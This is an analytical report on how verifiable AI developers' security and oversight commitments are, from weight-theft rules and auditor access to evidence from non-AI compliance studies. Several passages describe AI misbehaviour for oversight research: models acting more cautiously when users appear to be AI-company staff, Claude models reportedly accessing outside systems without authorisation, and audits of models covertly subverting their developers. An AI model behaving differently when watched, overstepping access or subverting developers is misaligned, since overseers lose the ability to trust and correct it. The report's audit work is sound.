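The code first requires the developer to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The developer must then put in place safeguards appropriate to that goal. An appendix lists specific safeguards, including a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a review at least every six months of who can access the weights. A developer may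 replace listed safeguards with others that achieve the same objectives. The security commitment doesn't cover a model less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not set a required level of security, but developers must follow their own frameworks and may not make materially false statements about doing so. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

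Under California's law, a company's own words become the requirement. If a developer writes that two people must approve every copy of the weights, one log entry with a single approver is enough to show a violation. If it writes that it uses "industry-leading security", the state's attorney general would struggle to prove a violation, so a cautious company lawyer has good reason to prefer the vaguer wording. Developers may also remove details from the published text to protect their security, but they must keep the full version for five years.

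SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency could copy a model and use it quietly for years without triggering that part of the duty, even if the developer discovered the theft.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a more demanding text, the RAISE Act, which called for "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately" reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act applies from January 2027. Like California's, it relies on a published framework, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

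The next table separates the security duties a regulator could test, given access to the company, from those it could only read and form an opinion about.

| Text | Could test | Could only read |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Whether the register matches the servers that hold weights, whether the weights are encrypted, whether access reviews took place on time | Whether the safeguards are enough for the attackers in the security goal, and whether a replacement is as good as the original |
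| SB 53 | Whether the company does the specific things its framework describes, and whether it reported a known incident on time | General descriptions of its security practices |
| RAISE Act | The same, with a 72-hour deadline for reports | The same |

The EU code is the strongest of the three on this measure because outsiders wrote part of the list. A developer in California could write an equally testable framework but doesn't have to. Neither approach shows whether the weights are safe from a capable thief. The state laws have one advantage over a vague duty to be secure, because a regulator can punish a company for breaking a specific promise without proving that its security was poor.

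### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

The large developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. In most of these frameworks, the company promises stronger security once a model can do more harm.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security levels (SLs) based on RAND's. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with cyberattacks and roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Using an outside scale makes the promise easier to compare with other companies' promises, but the promise still isn't fully verifiable, because nobody can confirm that RAND's measures would stop the attackers at a given level.

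Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* specifies the types of attackers to defend against. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a standard under which it aimed to be highly protected against most attempts to steal weights, including by criminal groups and corporate spies. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outbound bandwidth and a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. An auditor could test both of those controls, but "highly protected" and "most" are as hard to test as "resilient".

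The same policy shows how easily a company can change a promise it made to itself. Earlier that month, Anthropic had amended the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The change may well have been reasonable, because a trusted engineer with deep access is very hard to defend against, but it meant that Anthropic met a narrower requirement than the one it had published before. As with the email agent's policy, an auditor therefore needs to know which version the company claims to have met.

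OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with high capability. An internal group reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Outsiders could verify that the review took place if OpenAI showed them the records. The word "sufficiently" lets OpenAI set its own acceptance criterion, as the AI Act's rule on residual risk does for providers.

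### The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

Sixteen companies signed up to voluntary White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. One commitment was to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. A company could arguably have kept this promise by buying one more firewall, because the wording required investment but no particular result.

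Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric. The average score for model weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five therefore averaged about 54%, so the low overall average mostly reflects companies that had published nothing that earned credit under the rubric.

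The researchers could see only what the companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security that never discussed it would score zero, while one with careless staff and a detailed web page could score well. Some secrecy is justified, since a full description of the defences would help a thief. The result is good evidence that the public couldn't check this commitment, but weak evidence of which companies' weights were easiest to steal. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way others can verify.

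President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the current pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding.

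Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies promise internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The layers mainly cover what models do and include no specific promise to protect weights from theft.

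Companies make one promise that directly concerns security, which is to keep their models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". A single incident can show that a company has broken this promise, but a year without a reported incident would be much weaker evidence that it had kept it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

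The auditors instead assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is easier to verify than whether the controls are good, but the company decides what is intended. If a company intends its monitoring to examine 1% of its agents' actions, and it does, the control operates as intended even though 99% of the actions go unexamined.

The accord originally had no dates. In December the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to the deadlines in the table (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

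| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence that would settle it | What the company can still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Staff list and the team's written duties | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract | The auditor and the scope of the audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement | Which controls, and how soon |
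| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | A dated and approved document | How demanding the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and review compliance | Minutes, if the committee meets | Whether to meet at all, since it need only try |

Nearly all of these requirements are easy to verify and easy to meet. A journalist could check some of them on New Year's Day. A company can meet the requirement to hire an auditor by signing a contract for a week's work on one control, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

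Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess the companies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the criticism is correct. Without such rules, a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, and readers would have no common assurance level for judging how far to trust the report.

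The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because the companies have to hire their auditors in December but don't need to have minimum standards for the controls until January. A firm that follows ISAE 3000 needs suitable criteria before it accepts a job, so it would have to ask for the standards early or agree on other criteria with the company it is about to audit.

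## Who checks, and what must they be allowed to see?

A company can meet the White House's deadline for hiring an auditor and still show that auditor very little. Whether a requirement can be verified depends on its wording, who checks it, and what they are allowed to see.

One example is the requirement "only approved staff can copy the model weights". Even if a company keeps a dated list of approved staff and has defined copying, so the wording is clear, four checkers could reach very different conclusions about whether the company complies.

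| Checker | What they can see | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | The company's published policy and news reports | That the company claims to have such a rule |
| Customer | The same, plus a contract, answers to security questions and perhaps an audit summary | That the company has made a promise it could be sued over |
| Paid auditor | The approved list, permission settings, copying logs, staff and a test account | A fail if an unapproved account can copy the weights, or a pass for the storage systems the company disclosed |
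| Government inspector with powers to enter and demand records | The same, plus sites and records that the company didn't offer | The same, plus whether the company left storage systems off its list |

Even if the weights appeared on the internet, the public couldn't conclude that the company had failed the requirement, because an approved employee might have leaked them. Using the model doesn't show customers who can copy the weights. The auditor can reach a verdict, but it depends on the company's list of the places where it stores weights. An inspector can check that list against purchase records and by walking through the data centre, but could still miss a copy that nobody recorded.

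Legal powers don't replace expertise. An auditor who spends six months with the company's engineers may find more than an inspector who has a warrant but only one day. A standard should therefore state who checks each requirement and what that person may see.

The checker's identity can also affect how a model behaves in a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a study in which the research group Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users presented as employees of AI companies. An auditor working inside a company may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the company's customers do.

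### Self-attestation and the penalty for lying

The company itself has the best access and the strongest reason to report a pass. Self-attestation relies on the company's word, as the SL5 standard does when a company's own security officer accredits its buildings. The law can make these statements more reliable by punishing false ones.

In March 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published the Secure Software Development Attestation Form for companies that sell software to federal agencies. The chief executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, signed a statement that the company followed a list of secure development practices. The company could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor.

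The form warns that wilfully giving false or misleading information may violate section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, which carries up to five years in prison. But a prosecutor has to prove that the signatory knew the statement was false, so an honest mistake isn't a crime. Somebody also has to discover the falsehood, which is unlikely if nobody inspects the company.

As with the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, the threat works best for specific statements. On the form, the company states that it enforces multi-factor authentication, which means that staff need more than a password to log in to the systems where they build software. An investigator who finds such a system without it has good evidence that the statement was false. The company also states that it makes a "good-faith effort" to keep its sources of code trustworthy, which an executive can sign with little fear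 of prison.

In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the policy that had required federal agencies to collect the form, and let each agency decide whether to ask for it. Criminal law still applies to suppliers who sign it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Outside audits also rely partly on what the company tells the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because readers need to know how much. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

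| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | In three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks |
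| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some access to models' internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
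| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | The same, plus surprise inspections, tests of the hardware and several independent audit teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

To check the rule on copying weights, an AAL-1 auditor might read the policy and interview the head of security. An AAL-2 auditor could test permissions on a sample of storage systems, but would miss an engineer's forgotten copy on a server outside the sample. An AAL-3 auditor could pick any server. An AAL-4 auditor could arrive unannounced and use remote attestation to check what the chips were running.

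The levels grade confidence in a conclusion, so they don't show how secure a company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's security is very poor. A reader also has to check what the audit covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit of a well-protected public product may miss poorly protected storage for the model's weights, and a thief who takes the weights can run them without the product's safeguards.

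In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. It recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and expected it to become practical by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but the paper suggested that heavy investment might make AAL-3 feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits, but they know better than most what companies currently let outsiders see.

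### What auditors have tried since January

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent a month assessing the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. The pilot's length and METR's level of access fit AAL-1 best, although the assessment covered more than a single product.

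Testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which an outsider can't check by testing the model. In September, the heads of leading AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

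Anthropic and OpenAI have begun arranging internal access for outside assessors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving employee-like access in October and will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. This criticism seems right, because OpenAI describes the access as covering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

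Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, which is closer to AAL-2 in length. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

- training didn't give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong tests don't bring out subversion;
- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

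The claim about internal use resembles the email claim examined earlier. To support it, Apollo would need complete records and a reliable way to recognise subversion in them. The claim about detectable reasoning is even harder to support because it covers subversion that may never have happened.

The terms also show how an audit can still rely on self-attestation. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This keeps employees' offhand remarks from being published as findings, but it also lets the company block some evidence that only its staff could provide. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access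 to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use, so they probably won't establish who can copy the model weights. Conventional security auditors may examine part of this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, conventional security audits are mature, but outside assessment of how well model weights are protected is far less developed.

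### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditing could become rubber-stamping if companies pay for their own audits. Making the fee independent of the result helps a little, but the auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract.

Evaluators can face pressure over access as well as fees. METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026, but it also says that companies it has assessed have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure AI use. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report could lose access to the next model. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz reasonably compares to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer,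 but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an independent audit.

Auditors see the most when they work inside a company, but working there may also weaken their independence. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Rotating the team would help, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

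Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Other professions also limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are few clients, and an auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal amounts to keep each below 15%. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

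It also discusses several ways to change who pays:

- **Insurers** could pay, because they want an accurate estimate of the risk. But they would care most about losses they cover, and a policy might exclude theft by a foreign state.
- **A regulator** could pay auditors from a pool of money.
- **An industry levy** could fund audits through an independent body.
- **Business customers** in high-stakes fields could share the cost.

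The paper doesn't choose between these because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, to reduce reliance on assessors that companies select.

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If companies paid a levy but still picked their auditors, lenient firms would still win more work. A company could pay the whole bill without gaining much influence if an independent body assigned its auditor. The auditors would also need oversight, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

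### When the system changes after the audit

An auditor may find on Monday that only approved staff can copy the weights, and an administrator may give a contractor access on Tuesday. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, sets out a way to keep checking. ETSI labels the steps A0 to A5. Applied to the rule on copying, they might work like this:

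1. **A0, scoping.** The company collects the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to its system, including the rule on copying.
2. **A1, operationalisation.** It identifies the risks and turns each rule into something a program can measure. Here, the measure could be the number of accounts that can copy the weights but aren't on the approved list. The company sets the threshold at zero and schedules a check every hour.
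3. **A2, gathering evidence.** A program collects the current permissions and the approved list.
4. **A3, analysis.** The program compares them and finds the contractor's account.
5. **A4, reporting.** It changes the system's status to "non-compliant" and links the report to the evidence.
6. **A5, follow-up.** The company removes the account, and the next round of checks shows whether the fix worked.

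The company repeats steps A2 to A5 on a schedule, when it deploys a new model, or after a warning sign such as a security anomaly. It returns to A1 when the system or the rules change significantly. It can use the results for a self-assessment or pass them to an outside assessor. A certification body could also connect its own software to the results and maintain a "living certificate" that it renews or revokes as the results change.

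Automated checking suits requirements for which a program can read the relevant facts and apply the rule without judgement. A program can check whether files are encrypted, how old each credential is, or whether a cap on outbound data is switched on. It can't determine whether an employee deserved approval, or whether two people in a secure room were really watching each other. It can rerun a fixed set of prompt injections after every update, but this doesn't replace adaptive testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* sensibly recommends continuous monitoring for settings that change quickly, a review after major events such as a release, and a deep assessment once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as governance.

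The method makes checks more frequent but not more demanding. ETSI requires the company to justify its thresholds, but the company also leads in setting them. In ETSI's example, a customer support assistant must not put readable personal data in its answers or logs. The engineers allow up to 0.5%, partly because the detection tools raise false alarms. The scan finds 0.3%, and the system is reported as "conformant". At that rate, there would be 300 apparent leaks in 100,000 answers and log entries, although the requirement allows none.

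The company also supplies the evidence, and ETSI makes it responsible for the integrity of what it sends to a certification body. But an outside assessor who receives only the company's feed has no independent evidence to check it against, like an auditor who has only an agent's own log. For the rule on copying, the assessor could use a read-only account to collect the permissions directly from the cloud provider.

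ETSI also specifies what different readers should receive. Assessors get the test protocols, results and audit logs, while regulators get the conformity status, the deviations and a map to the legal requirements. With only these, a regulator could see that the system failed but couldn't repeat the check. The public gets summaries on fairness, transparency and safety, with no mention of security.

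### How much has to stay secret?

AI companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Sharing secrets with an auditor also means they could be stolen from the auditor. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, someone stole a key for using public models, and in the other, someone systematically probed its public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was accessed in either incident.

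This is a strong argument against publishing the information, but a weaker one against showing it to auditors in confidence. An auditor can work in the company's offices on the company's computers, sign a confidentiality agreement and leave without any files. Different auditors can examine different parts of the company, so that no single person learns everything. Many checks also don't require access to the most valuable secrets. For example, to find out who can copy the weights, an auditor needs to see the permissions, the approved list and the logs, but not the weights.

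Some tests do need the model itself. In a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, an auditor's test can run on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research group FAR.AI, lists other approaches, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a precise statement about data without revealing the data. For example, a company might prove that every account in a hidden list also appears in a hidden list of approved staff, though the auditor would still need to know that both lists were genuine.

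Readers of a public report have to trust the auditor about whatever the company removed. METR (2025) read the full and redacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version containing five passages missing from the public one, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This statement helps readers judge whether the missing material would change the result.

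Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company would keep the right to redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo objects to any such right, and the law professor Lilian Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A ban on redaction seems too strict for security reports, but Edwards has a point, because an unfavourable finding about security will often contain sensitive details.

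OpenAI's agreement with Apollo handles redaction fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can assess. The agreement would be better still if somebody outside both organisations could settle disputes. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with both the full and redacted versions could compare them and ask the company to justify each redaction.

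## Do testable requirements make systems more secure?

Testable requirements probably help, but the evidence is indirect. An ideal study would assign testable requirements to some organisations and vague ones to similar organisations, then compare the number of break-ins. Researchers have mostly used easier methods, such as reading standards closely to see how an organisation could comply and still be insecure, or testing the companies that check compliance. Their results are evidence against vague requirements, but they also show that a specific requirement can do harm, and that a good one achieves little if the checker ignores it.

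### Five audits under a vague standard

US forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to judge whether a suspect's DNA could be in a sample from a crime scene. A laboratory has to test the software before using it in casework, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for those tests. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treated the tests as audits and asked whether an audit could meet the standard's requirements but not its aims.

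They found five public audit reports, all on a program called STRmix. They listed every "shall" requirement in the standard that applied to laboratories and chose the most permissive reading where the wording was ambiguous. They then looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement, and all five audits passed.

According to the standard's fact sheet, an audit should establish the range of DNA profiles for which the software works well. None of the five set such a limit. This matters in court because US judges have excluded results when a sample fell outside the limits the laboratory had set from its own tests. If a laboratory sets no limits, a judge has nothing to compare the sample with.

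The wording of the standard explains much of this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" what happens when an analyst misjudges how many people's DNA is in a sample. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated that number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which they wouldn't know in a real case, and could still claim to comply. The standard also calls for "sufficient" studies. To test whether repeated runs gave similar results, Maryland's police laboratory used one sample and New York's used eight.

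The permissive reading makes the main result less surprising, since a reader who accepts any passage that might count will pass most reports. A strict accreditor might have failed some of them. The sample is also small compared with the roughly 90 US laboratories that use STRmix. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. The study didn't measure whether any court reached a wrong verdict.

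Still, a laboratory could defend any of these audits as compliant, even though three of them came before the standard and a fourth didn't mention it. These laboratories could therefore have met the standard without changing anything they did. At least one federal court has counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

### Scores for three AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) examines NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the British data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. It reports 136 security concerns and some alarming percentages, but the percentages don't measure how secure any system is.

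Five researchers read each text line by line and recorded a concern wherever following the text as written could weaken security. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two. A concern they considered likely (4) and moderately severe (2) scored 8, which counts as high risk. Four industry experts checked a subset, and a concern was kept if at least three of them agreed.

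The paper's main figure is the "compliance-security gap", which it gives as 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the British toolkit. The figure is the share of the researchers' own concerns that they rated high or extremely high, although its name suggests the share of risks that remain after a company complies. Counts elsewhere in the paper give different results of 63% for NIST (49 of 78), 61% for ALTAI (17 of 28) and 63% for the toolkit (19 of 30). These shares are too close to support the original ranking.

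A second score is supposed to show how exposed each framework leaves a system to attack. For each root cause, such as vague wording, it multiplies the cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk, then adds up the results. The result mostly reflects whether the concerns share a cause. A framework with only two concerns, both caused by vague wording, would get the worst possible score of 1, while one with 100 equally serious concerns spread evenly over four causes would get 0.25. ALTAI scored worst, at 0.51, largely because 19 of its 28 concerns shared one cause.

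The paper is more useful as a list of phrases that an auditor couldn't apply, such as "acceptable limits" with no limits given and "regular tracking" with no interval. However, the three frameworks were written as broad guidance on risk, data protection and ethics, not as security standards. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge this but say that many organisations use them as security standards, in which case those organisations are partly to blame.

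### What perfect compliance leaves open

More specific standards have problems too. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined three US security standards: the tax agency's rules for protecting tax data, the payment card industry's PCI DSS, and part of the rules for the electric grid. They asked what could still go wrong if an organisation followed every line perfectly. At least three experienced researchers read each standard and kept only the concerns they all agreed on.

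| Standard | Requirements | Concerns | Missing detail or vague wording | Could lead to a data breach | Unenforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 41 | 37 | 3 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 39 | 7 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 100 | 45 | 3 |

Four compliance experts then assessed 49 of the concerns. They had seen 36 cause problems in practice, considered 10 plausible and rejected 3. They confirmed 35 of the 40 concerns about the tax and card data standards, but only 1 of the 9 about the grid standard, where the expert had helped write the rules. The 49 included most of the highest-risk concerns, so experts might confirm a smaller share of the other 99.

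About two thirds of the concerns arose because a requirement wasn't specific enough. For example, the card standard required companies to fix the flaws that a penetration test (a simulated attack) revealed, but set no deadline. The tax standard required a review of access rules after any "significant change" without defining "significant", so a reviewer could treat every change as insignificant. Adding a deadline to the first requirement and a definition to the second would fix both problems.

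Other concerns arose from requirements that were perfectly checkable:

- The tax standard required staff to change their passwords regularly. This encourages people to write passwords down near their desks, so the rule made some organisations less secure than they might have been without it.
- It also required a check on every third piece of electronic media to confirm that its data had been destroyed. A memory stick counted the same as a disk holding thousands of times more data.
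- The card standard had auditors run extra checks only on companies that used certain kinds of scanning and monitoring. A company could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not having the safeguards.
- The grid standard required companies to keep logs for 90 days, although a skilled attacker can stay hidden in a network for years.

The study shows that complying with these standards isn't enough to be secure. It can't show that compliance is useless, because it didn't compare compliant organisations with non-compliant ones. Its best-known example is the retailer Target, which auditors certified under the card standard in September 2013, two months before a huge data breach. That case also shows that certification isn't enough, but not how many other breaches certification prevents.

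### Scanners that certified a broken shop

Even a clear, sensible requirement depends on someone checking it properly. Online shops that take card payments must pass a regular remote scan, and most are too small to need an on-site audit as well. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a working shop site with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scanner could in principle find 29 of them, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before certification.

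The researchers ordered scans of the shop from six services. After each scan, they fixed only what the service told them to fix, then ordered another, until the service certified the shop. All six certified it with major flaws still in place.

| Scanner | Approved by the industry council | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Fixes demanded | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 21 | 7 |
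| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 10 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 3 | 25 |

(Fixing one flaw sometimes removed another. Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they use the same scanning system, although one costs six times as much.)

None of the six services noticed that an attacker could type database commands into the shop's login form, though Rahaman and colleagues accept that this flaw is difficult to detect remotely. Other failures are harder to excuse. All six reported that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the scanning guidelines clearly treat as an automatic failure, but only two demanded a fix and the other four certified the shop.

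A shop that wants a certificate with little work has a reason to prefer a lenient scanner. To keep lenient scanners out, the industry requires services to pass a test on a deliberately flawed site before it approves them, much like the reference systems suggested earlier for testers of AI. The approved services passed that test but still left between 7 and 18 flaws in the researchers' shop. They may have tuned their scanners to the known test, or the test may have been too easy. A standards body should therefore vary its test systems and keep testing services after it approves them, preferably without telling them.

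The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This figure is weaker evidence because they assumed, without checking, that the sites were certified. The most common of these flaws, found on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on code loaded from elsewhere. Only 5% had a database open to the internet.

### Do certified organisations have fewer incidents?

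The closest evidence linking certification with real attacks comes from the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies organisations that have five basic technical controls in place. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate, and presented this as proof that the scheme works.

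The figure is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that certification reduces incidents. Organisations that volunteer for a scheme few others join probably care more about security than most, and might have had fewer incidents anyway. According to The Record, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate in early 2024.

An invented example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose certification has no effect. Only careful firms get certified, but a fifth of uncertified firms are careful too. Each year 0.4% of careful firms and 6% of careless ones make a claim. The claim rate is then 0.4% among certified firms and about 4.9% among the rest, so certified firms are 92% less likely to claim. The example assumes that careless firms claim 15 times as often as careful ones, which seems a lot, so selection may not explain the whole difference,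 but it could easily explain much of it.

CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier figure based on a better comparison. In a 2023 government review, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. Differences in coverage therefore can't explain the gap, though it could still arise because certified organisations are more careful in general. CyberSmart also reports that 80% of survey respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, but this is a measure of opinion rather than of the scheme's effect.

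Selection bias matters less when certification is mandatory. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a large supply chain in which certification became mandatory and security incidents fell by around 80%. This is probably the most persuasive of the three figures, but the fall may have other explanations. A company may require certification after an unusually bad year, when incidents would have fallen anyway, or it may introduce other safeguards at the same time. Suppliers may also report fewer incidents for fear of losing their certificates.

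These figures don't show whether *testing* the controls makes a difference. The scheme has a basic level, which relies on the organisation's own answers, and a "Plus" level, where an outsider tests the same controls. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* counts 27,027 certified organisations in the year to May 2023, of which 8,407 also held Plus. Comparing the two groups' claim rates would be very informative, though more careful organisations may again be more likely to choose Plus. A large buyer could avoid that problem by requiring Plus from its suppliers in stages and choosing at random which suppliers go first.

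### Specific rules or broad goals?

Critics say specific rules turn security into paperwork, go out of date and draw effort away from more important work. *COMMAND* (2022) argues that following the Common Criteria becomes "more about compliance and paperwork" and probably diverts resources from real security. Defenders reply that broad goals let weak security pass and leave regulators with nothing to enforce.

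The criticism about paperwork has some support. Officials in New York City told Stevens and colleagues that preparing for one inspection under the tax standard had occupied their compliance team and several technicians for about four months. Another organisation had a tenth of its staff working only on compliance. This is a lot of staff time, but nobody measured what the staff would otherwise have done. Some might have improved security in ways that no standard mentions, and others might have done unrelated work.

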